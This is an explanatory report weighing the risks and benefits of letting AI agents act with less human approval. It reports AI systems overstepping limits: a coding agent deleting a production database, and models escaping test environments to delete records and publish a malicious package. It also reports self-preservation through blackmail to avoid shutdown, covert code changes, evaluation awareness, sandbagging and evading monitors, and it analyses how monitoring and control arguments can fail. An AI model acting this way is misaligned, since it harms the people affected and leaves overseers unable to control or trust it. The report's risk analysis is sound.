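# How much risk from more autonomous AI systems to accept for their expected benefits

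## What is being decided?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as editing files, running commands, filling in forms and sending messages. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person checks its work. More freedom lets the agent finish more work with less human time, but it also lets mistakes and unwanted actions take effect before anyone can step in. With most agents in use today, the damage might be a lost database or a leaked password. Some researchers and heads of AI companies think the most capable systems could also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, though they disagree about how likely this is.

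### Approving a coding agent's commands

A company whose programmers use a coding agent might keep a test copy of its software, called staging, and a live version that customers depend on, called production. The company can make the agent ask before every command or let it work without asking.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains why its coding agent no longer asks by default for approval of each command. Since August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans run in "auto mode", in which an automated check reads each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A company's administrators can set a different default or switch auto mode off.

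The case for the change rests largely on evidence that people are poor at reviewing an agent's actions. Users of Claude Code accept 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a vendor, gave them coding work, and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. After 50 or more earlier prompts, the testers' rate fell to about 5 percent. The gap may be smaller in practice, since the testers had no project of their own to lose and the company that commissioned the study sells the product. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, though these figures don't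 measure the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production.

In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with a single unreviewed call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, whose system then wiped the backups too. The outage lasted 30 hours. According to Techzine, the agent was working in a staging environment when it hit a problem with credentials and tried to fix it unprompted. It used an access token that was meant for a limited function but in practice opened much of the company's infrastructure. The token gave the agent permission to delete live data, though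 by the founder's account nobody at PocketOS had chosen to allow that.

Some companies may instead be tightening human review of AI-assisted work. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies having such a rule and says only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI.

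### Larger decisions of the same form

AI laboratories face the same trade-off with more at stake when they decide whether to release a finished model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company's head of safety systems said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence is much of what makes an agent useful, but it also keeps the agent going when it meets a restriction meant to stop it.

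A laboratory can use a model internally before releasing it, and the decision to do so is separate from the decision to release. An internal agent may have access to the laboratory's code, its computers and the training of other models, so an error or hostile act there could have wider effects than one on a customer's laptop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

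AI developers have to decide how much of the research behind new AI systems to hand over to existing ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point, where a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic had not reached it, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, while people still chose the goals and judged the results. A laboratory will probably make this decision gradually, by handing over one task and then a longer one. Once the models write code faster than people can read it, human review becomes the bottleneck, and the laboratory is tempted to review less. Anthropic expects systems that can build their own successors to do enormous good in science and healthcare, but says they might also raise the risk of humans losing control.

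The first decision is whether to train a more capable model. Here too, the companies have recently held back for a time. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. Beaumont reports that OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance in this way is called pacing.

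Each of these decisions involves how to reduce the risk as well as whether to accept it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the odds in AI development aren't fixed, because careful training, testing, and a developer's willingness to hold a model back all change them. Amodei runs a company whose whole strategy depends on this being true, but the point still holds in smaller cases. PocketOS would have taken less risk with the same agent if it had given the agent an access token with narrow permissions and kept backups out of its reach.

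### Permission and ability

Autonomy is how much an AI system may decide and do without a person approving each step, while capability is what the system is able to do. People often confuse the two, partly because developers tend to give more capable models more autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue for distinguishing them in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a less capable one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined job. In their view, developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and it need not rise as the model improves.

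Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea machines, and also cites the levels of driving automation that rules for cars now build on. Feng and colleagues define their five levels by what the user still has to do.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
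|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Gives feedback, pauses the work, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but stops at obstacles and consequential actions | Approves, refuses, supplies passwords |
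| 5 | Observer | Works alone throughout | Reads the log, uses an emergency off-switch |

Products already span the whole range. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents, using public documentation. Ordinary chat assistants sat at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser reached level 4 or 5, with little chance for the user to intervene midway. On business platforms, people kept close control while designing an agent (levels 1 and 2), but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a change in a database.

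An agent's level of autonomy on paper can differ from its level in practice. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and users who accept 97 percent of prompts are close to that. They are nominally approvers, but their role is closer to that of an observer. PocketOS had the reverse problem, since the company assigned a task in staging but the token allowed far more.

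Separating an AI system's autonomy from its capability shows two ways to take on risk. A company can widen an agent's permissions, or it can keep them the same and swap in a stronger model, which can do more, good or bad, with the same access. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale in 2023 that links the two ideas. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities progress. The scale may well describe what companies tend to do, but separating the two is more useful for deciding what to permit.

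### Weighing rare disasters against ordinary gains

Some of the harm at issue comes from plain error. Some comes from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. In a mild case, an agent borrows an access token to get past an obstacle, using unintended means toward an ordinary goal. In the severe case, a capable system works toward a goal of its own and resists correction. Conflict between systems can also cause harm, even without misalignment. Two agents bargaining for rival companies or states may each do what their owners want and still bring about a result that both owners wanted to avoid, because each makes threats and neither backs down.

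The standard way to put such harms on the same scale as the gains is to calculate expected utility, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Hansson (2004) notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that all the major variants of technological risk analysis are based on this model, and that professionals often use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity.

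Suppose, as an invented example, that giving an agent more freedom produces a benefit of 100 units if all goes well and a loss of 1,000,000 if it goes very badly. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected value is 99.9 minus 1,000, or about −900, even though all goes well 999 times in 1,000. At 1 in 100,000 it is about +90, and the break-even point is near 1 in 10,000. This is tail risk, a low-probability outcome so harmful that it can dominate the average. A long safe record is weak evidence about tail risk, because a hundred safe deployments in a row would be unsurprising at any of these three probabilities, even though the expected value is negative at the highest and positive at the lowest.

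A single probability is also a poor fit for a decision that keeps running. An agent with standing permissions works today, tomorrow and next year. For that, analysts use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the idea to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe within the period is

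$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

To derive the formula, we divide the period into many short steps of length $\Delta t$. If the hazard in a step is $h$, the chance of surviving that step is roughly $1 - h\,\Delta t$. The chance of surviving every step is the product of these terms, which approaches $e^{-H}$ as the steps shrink. The chance of catastrophe is therefore $1 - e^{-H}$.

At 1 percent a month for a year, $H$ is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and $P$ is about 11 percent. $P$ is slightly below 12 percent because a later month matters only if the earlier ones passed safely. The same monthly rate gives 45 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. If the hazard is cut to 0.1 percent a month, ten years carry the same 11 percent as one year at the higher rate. A constant hazard is a simplification, since a stronger model may raise it and better safeguards may lower it, but the formula still holds with $H$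 as the sum of the monthly hazards.

Gan also splits the hazard by source, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed. Permissions for an existing agent mostly affect state hazard, while training the next model also adds step hazard.

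Limits on these risks take two main forms. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company or government will accept. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability, such as being able to carry out AI research unaided, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. Gan's example of a risk threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed capping the existential risk each frontier company may incur, for instance at 1 percent a month. Because the cap applies to each company, the total risk allowed grows with the number of companies. If four companies each incurred the full 1 percent a month for a year, and each added a separate hazard, $H$ would be 0.48 and the combined probability about 38 percent.

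### Who decides, who gains and who is exposed

Expected utility adds everyone's gains and losses into one total, which hides who gains and who loses. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes sorting the people concerned into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit, and those who decide. One person can hold more than one role, and some combinations are ethically problematic, such as when someone decides and benefits while others carry most of the risk. Hansson intends this exercise to supplement the usual analysis of probabilities and severities.

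At PocketOS, the parties that made the decisions were only partly the ones that were harmed. The company chose to use the agent, stood to gain from faster work, and was harmed by the result. But Railway had designed a system in which one call could destroy the backups, and PocketOS's customers, the car-rental firms, had chosen neither the agent nor the token. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records harm to the company and its customers.

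At a frontier AI laboratory, a few executives decide whether to train or deploy a model, sometimes within limits set by a government. Investors, staff and paying customers benefit first, and if the research goes well, many other people benefit later, including patients. An existential catastrophe would harm everyone, including people in countries with no say over the company and people not yet born. The executives would be among the victims, so they have some reason to be careful. But they would also receive a far larger share of the gains than almost anyone else, so a risk that seems acceptable to them may not seem acceptable to others.

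## What is gained when AI systems act with less supervision?

Heads of AI companies talk most about medical and economic gains. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly raise economic growth. Such hopes depend mainly on more capable models, which can be worth a great deal even if someone checks everything they do. A company deciding whether to stop approving an agent's actions needs to know how much more it would gain from the same model without approval, for example in time saved. Most published measurements combine the gains from better models with the gains from less supervision.

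### The length of task that models can finish

The best-known measure of what models can do alone is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task with no human help. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

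$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, that chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. This horizon measures how hard the work is for a person, not how long an agent should be left alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models do less well on work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays METR's findings that its staff considered none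 of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though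 both are tenfold gains.

Time horizons on real work may be far shorter than those on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success from a general index of model capability, then compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that were impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But office tasks usually depend on context that benchmarks leave out, and METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier work.

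### An eleven-day proof

Removing the need for approval saves the most time when an agent takes very many small steps. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents' job was to write out a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

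Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline from August 7 to August 17. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform that coordinated the work, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. Anthropic puts the output at about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes dozens of agents working under one researcher.

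At that pace the agents proved nearly two theorems a minute, day and night. A person who spent one minute approving each theorem would have needed about 490 hours, or about 12 working weeks, to approve what the agents proved in eleven days. Skipping those approvals risked little, because Lean rejects false steps and a failed proof harms nobody. The finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders, so a reader mainly has to confirm that the final statement is the right one. Few jobs have a checker this reliable and easy to run. For example, an agent that reorganises a company's customer records has nothing comparable to catch its errors.

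### What users do when they can choose

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions from ordinary use. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so many of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and interrupting.

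The longest 0.1 percent of Claude Code's unbroken runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. Because the increase was smooth, with no jump at each new model, Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. This is some of the better evidence that permission, and not only ability, was a limit. Longer runs aren't necessarily more useful, though. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The model and the product were changing over the same months, so the drop in interventions may be more a result of the improvement than a cause of it.

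The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode, where an automated check replaces permission prompts, ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Anthropic doesn't say how it made the comparison. Busy programmers may be more likely to turn on auto mode, and a pull request can be trivial or wrong. A convincing test would give everyone the same model, assign the permission setting at random, and count the finished work that people accepted.

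Any real gain probably comes from less waiting. Human oversight becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or many run in parallel, as Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*. For example, an agent that stops at midnight to ask for permission does nothing until someone answers in the morning.

### Faster AI research

The companies' accounts conflict on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the central estimate, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times,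 and AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, judges that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The evidence for acceleration relies heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz grants that, from public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same.

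In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists build its successors. Both statements can be true if each advance is harder than the last, because AI help might then be keeping progress steady.

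A laboratory can automate most of its coding and still gain only modestly, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. A ten-hour project might consist of five hours of writing code, two of reviewing it, and three of choosing the goal and judging the results. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. Dropping review would have saved 20 percent of the time on the original project, but it would save 36 percent on the faster one. A better model therefore makes review a larger share of the project's time, even when the review itself hasn't changed.

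Economy-wide productivity figures don't yet show a jump. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. An average this broad could miss large gains in software, and companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

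### When review is worth its cost

Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one action, including the reviewer's time and the agent's wait. Say the action is harmful with probability *p*, a harmful action does damage *L*, and review catches a share *q* of harmful actions. Without review, the expected loss per action is *pL*. With review, the expected total is *c* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. Dropping review is cheaper only when *pL* is less than that total, which simplifies to

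$$c > q\,p\,L.$$

The right-hand side is the expected saving from dropping review. It excludes the value of having a better model, because the company has the same model with or without review. The hope that AI will cure diseases therefore supports dropping approval only to the extent that approvals are delaying the cures.

Suppose a company spends $2 to review each action its AI system takes, review catches half of harmful actions, and 1 action in 100,000 does $100,000 of damage. The expected saving per action is 0.5 × 0.00001 × $100,000 = $0.50, so the company should drop review. If each action also has a 1-in-100-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the expected saving rises by 0.5 × 0.00000001 × $1,000,000,000 = $5, to $5.50, and review is worth keeping. Yet if the company dropped review, it would still have about a 90 percent chance of taking ten million actions without a $1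 billion loss.

The assumption that a person clicking through prompts catches half of harmful actions is generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 percent. At that rate, human review saves $1.50 per action, less than it costs, even with the billion-dollar loss counted. The automated check caught 89 percent, which would save $9.79 per action. Adding a human reviewer would save only about six cents more, because the check let through 116 of the 1,053 test commands and the testers stopped only 6 of those 116. These estimates assume that either kind of review catches rare disasters as often as ordinary accidents. It may catch them less often, since a disaster could begin with a command that looks harmless.

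Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This lowers *L*, so it helps whether or not anyone reviews the agents' actions.

A company can also review only some actions. Anthropic's analysis of agent use found that only 0.8 percent of actions through its public interface appeared irreversible. If all the ordinary harm in the example came from those actions, reviewing one of them would save $0.50 ÷ 0.008 = $62.50, and reviewing any other action would save nothing. A company could therefore be right to drop review for most actions but keep it for deletions and payments. People may also pay more attention to such requests. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the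 plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Sorting the actions is the weak point of this approach, because a model made Anthropic's classifications and a series of reversible steps can add up to serious harm.

### Who pays for the rare disaster

Now suppose the company can pay at most $10 million before it goes bankrupt. The billion-dollar loss would then cost the company only $10 million, and its expected saving from review falls from $5.50 to $0.55. The company drops review, and other people could bear up to $990 million of the damage. Its managers may know the probabilities exactly and break no law. With the other numbers unchanged, the company would need about $300 million of its own money at stake before review paid for itself.

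Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Making the company liable for all the harm it causes doesn't solve it, because a court can't collect money that the company doesn't have. Liability works well for an ordinary $100,000 accident, which the company might otherwise leave its customers to pay for, but badly for a disaster whose damages exceed the company's assets. It can't compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe.

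Compulsory insurance could correct more of the problem. In the example, an insurer that covered every loss at expected cost would charge $11 per action without review and $5.50 with it, so the company would spend $2 on review to save $5.50 in premiums. The company wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because $9.90 of the $11 covers losses beyond the first $10 million, which it wouldn't have to pay if it went bankrupt.

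The insurer must be able to tell whether a company reviews actions, and to price a 1-in-100-million event that has never happened. If it charges every company $11, they lose the incentive to review. The insurer must also be able to pay claims. Insurers rely on most customers not having a loss at the same time, but thousands of companies may run the same AI model, and one fault could make them all claim at once. Insuring American nuclear reactors poses a similar difficulty. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, reactor operators must carry private insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but the law caps what they owe in total.

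In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested that courts could get around the payment limit by awarding punitive damages after a smaller accident if the same conduct had also risked a disaster too large to compensate. To make the company in the example account for the full $11 of expected harm, a court would have to charge it about $1.09 million for each $100,000 accident, an amount the company could afford. This gives the right incentive only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones. A system that behaved well until it had the means to do great harm might cause no small accidents for a court to punish.

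## How likely is serious harm from misaligned systems, and how good are the estimates?

The review calculation above used an invented 1-in-100-million chance of a billion-dollar loss, and nobody knows the real figure. Ordinary failures by AI agents happen often enough to be counted, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so any estimate of the probability of one has to be inferred from smaller incidents, tests, or expert judgment. Published estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from below 0.001 percent to above 70 percent.

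### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious misaligned behaviour on record in 2026 occurred while developers were testing how well their models could hack. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30 after searching its records, and a fourth case came to light in August. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

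All four Anthropic cases happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. It was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it had reached a real company, assumed the company was a permitted target because it shared the fictional target's name, and deleted records there. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it realised they were real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

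In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record, with clearer signs that the model's surroundings were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the cases to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

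Incidents like these prove that a kind of failure can happen, but are a poor guide to how often it does. The July search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the three incidents found there involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Yet when Anthropic rebuilt the main features of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The rates differ so much because they cover different situations. Most of the 141,000 runs presumably had a solution inside the exercise, while the rebuilt task had none. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, we would need to know how often real work puts an agent in that position.

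Other facts about the incidents support both lower and higher estimates. The models were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and the company reports that the automated check behind auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. However, the incidents went unnoticed until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and Anthropic's pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad, but it did not cover a separate case involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

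Researchers can also stage worrying situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In earlier experiments by the same group, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Such studies can reveal a failure before it does any damage. But researchers choose scenarios likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in simulations is weak evidence of the rate in real workplaces.

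### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single agent. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the same argument about flight software in 1993 and concluded that testing alone could not establish reliability at that level.

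An AI company can run a million agents at once and collect three billion hours of operation in about four months. Those hours aren't independent, because a million copies of one model share the same flaws, and a flaw that needs an unusual trigger can stay hidden in all of them until the trigger appears. The company would also probably have replaced the model by the time it had collected those hours.

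The bound also helps interpret developers' results. OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra did much better on the test, but zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of 0.3 percent. Even low rates matter because a popular agent may take on millions of tasks.

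There is enough data on milder failures to measure their rate directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety checks or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. In all of these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. The rate is reassuring for any single task, but it allows up to 100 cases per million completions. It includes only what the monitors caught, so an agent that quietly did poor work on safety research might not be counted. It also doesn't show how often a model would do something far worse, because the causes may be different.

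### Tests that models recognise

The 3/*n* bound assumes that a model behaves the same way in trials as in use, which may not be true if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra and found high rates of evaluation awareness. Apollo therefore concluded, as Transformer reports, that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it covertly sandbagged (performed badly on purpose). According to Mowshowitz's commentary of November 2026, the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

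An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a model can recognise a test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, meaning that it would misbehave if it thought nobody was testing it. A misaligned model that can't recognise the test misbehaves in it 90 percent of the time, and a well-aligned model never does. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. But if a misaligned model recognises the test 95 percent of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the same result lowers that chance only to 9.6 percent. Repeating the test hardly helps if the model can recognise it by the same clue each time.

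A model that knows it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 through its replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the two models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company found concerning. In every case, they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Similarly, a person might shoot at targets in a video game and never hurt anyone outside it. However, Mythos 5 had also stated that its environment was simulated when it was on the real internet.

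Testers face a related problem when a new model replaces the one they tested. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. When the much stronger Mythos Preview arrived, Anthropic argued that the good record of earlier models was some evidence about the new one. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company admitted that it gave this argument less weight than before because the new model was so much more capable. A weaker model may have behaved well partly because it could not have succeeded at misbehaving. Testers must therefore judge how many of the old model's safe hours should count toward the new one, because the 3/*n* formula doesn't determine this.

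OpenAI doesn't dispute the general point. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in a note added six days after publication, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Anthropic's case for a "low" risk

Since tests can't settle the matter, developers combine them with arguments about what a misaligned model could do and who would notice. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026. It covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July, including an unreleased one called Model 2 that staff use heavily. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic assesses whether a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It considers eight ways a model could do this, including by undermining safety research,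 planting flaws in future models, and copying itself to outside computers.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the structure of the argument. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts. One is misalignment that it already knows about. Another is unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations, and the last is unknown misalignment that appears only in special ones. For each part it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent:

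$$R = \sum_i p_i \, h_i \, u_i.$$

Anthropic argues for a verbal rating of each term in the formula rather than a number. It argues that known misalignment does little catastrophic harm, because the models are trying to finish their tasks, and that broad unknown misalignment is very unlikely, because training, testing and internal use would probably have exposed it. Anthropic is less confident about misalignment that appears only in special situations. For that case, it relies on the claim that a model would need several attempts to do serious damage and that monitors would catch at least one.

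Most of this argument depends on one premise, that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If a model did have them, the absence of observed misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence of safety, and several parts of the argument would fail together. Anthropic acknowledges this. Such a shared failure can greatly increase the total risk. Suppose that harm occurs only if training and monitoring both fail, and that each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the risk is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, and both safeguards fail whenever it does, the risk is about 1 in 100.

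The evidence for the premise comes mainly from tests of whether a model can complete a hidden side task without detection. In one such test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, released after the Risk Report, succeeded in up to 22 percent of attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15 percent against an older monitor. Anthropic judged that the change did not significantly weaken the premise. As described above, however, a model with strong covert capabilities could hide them during these tests.

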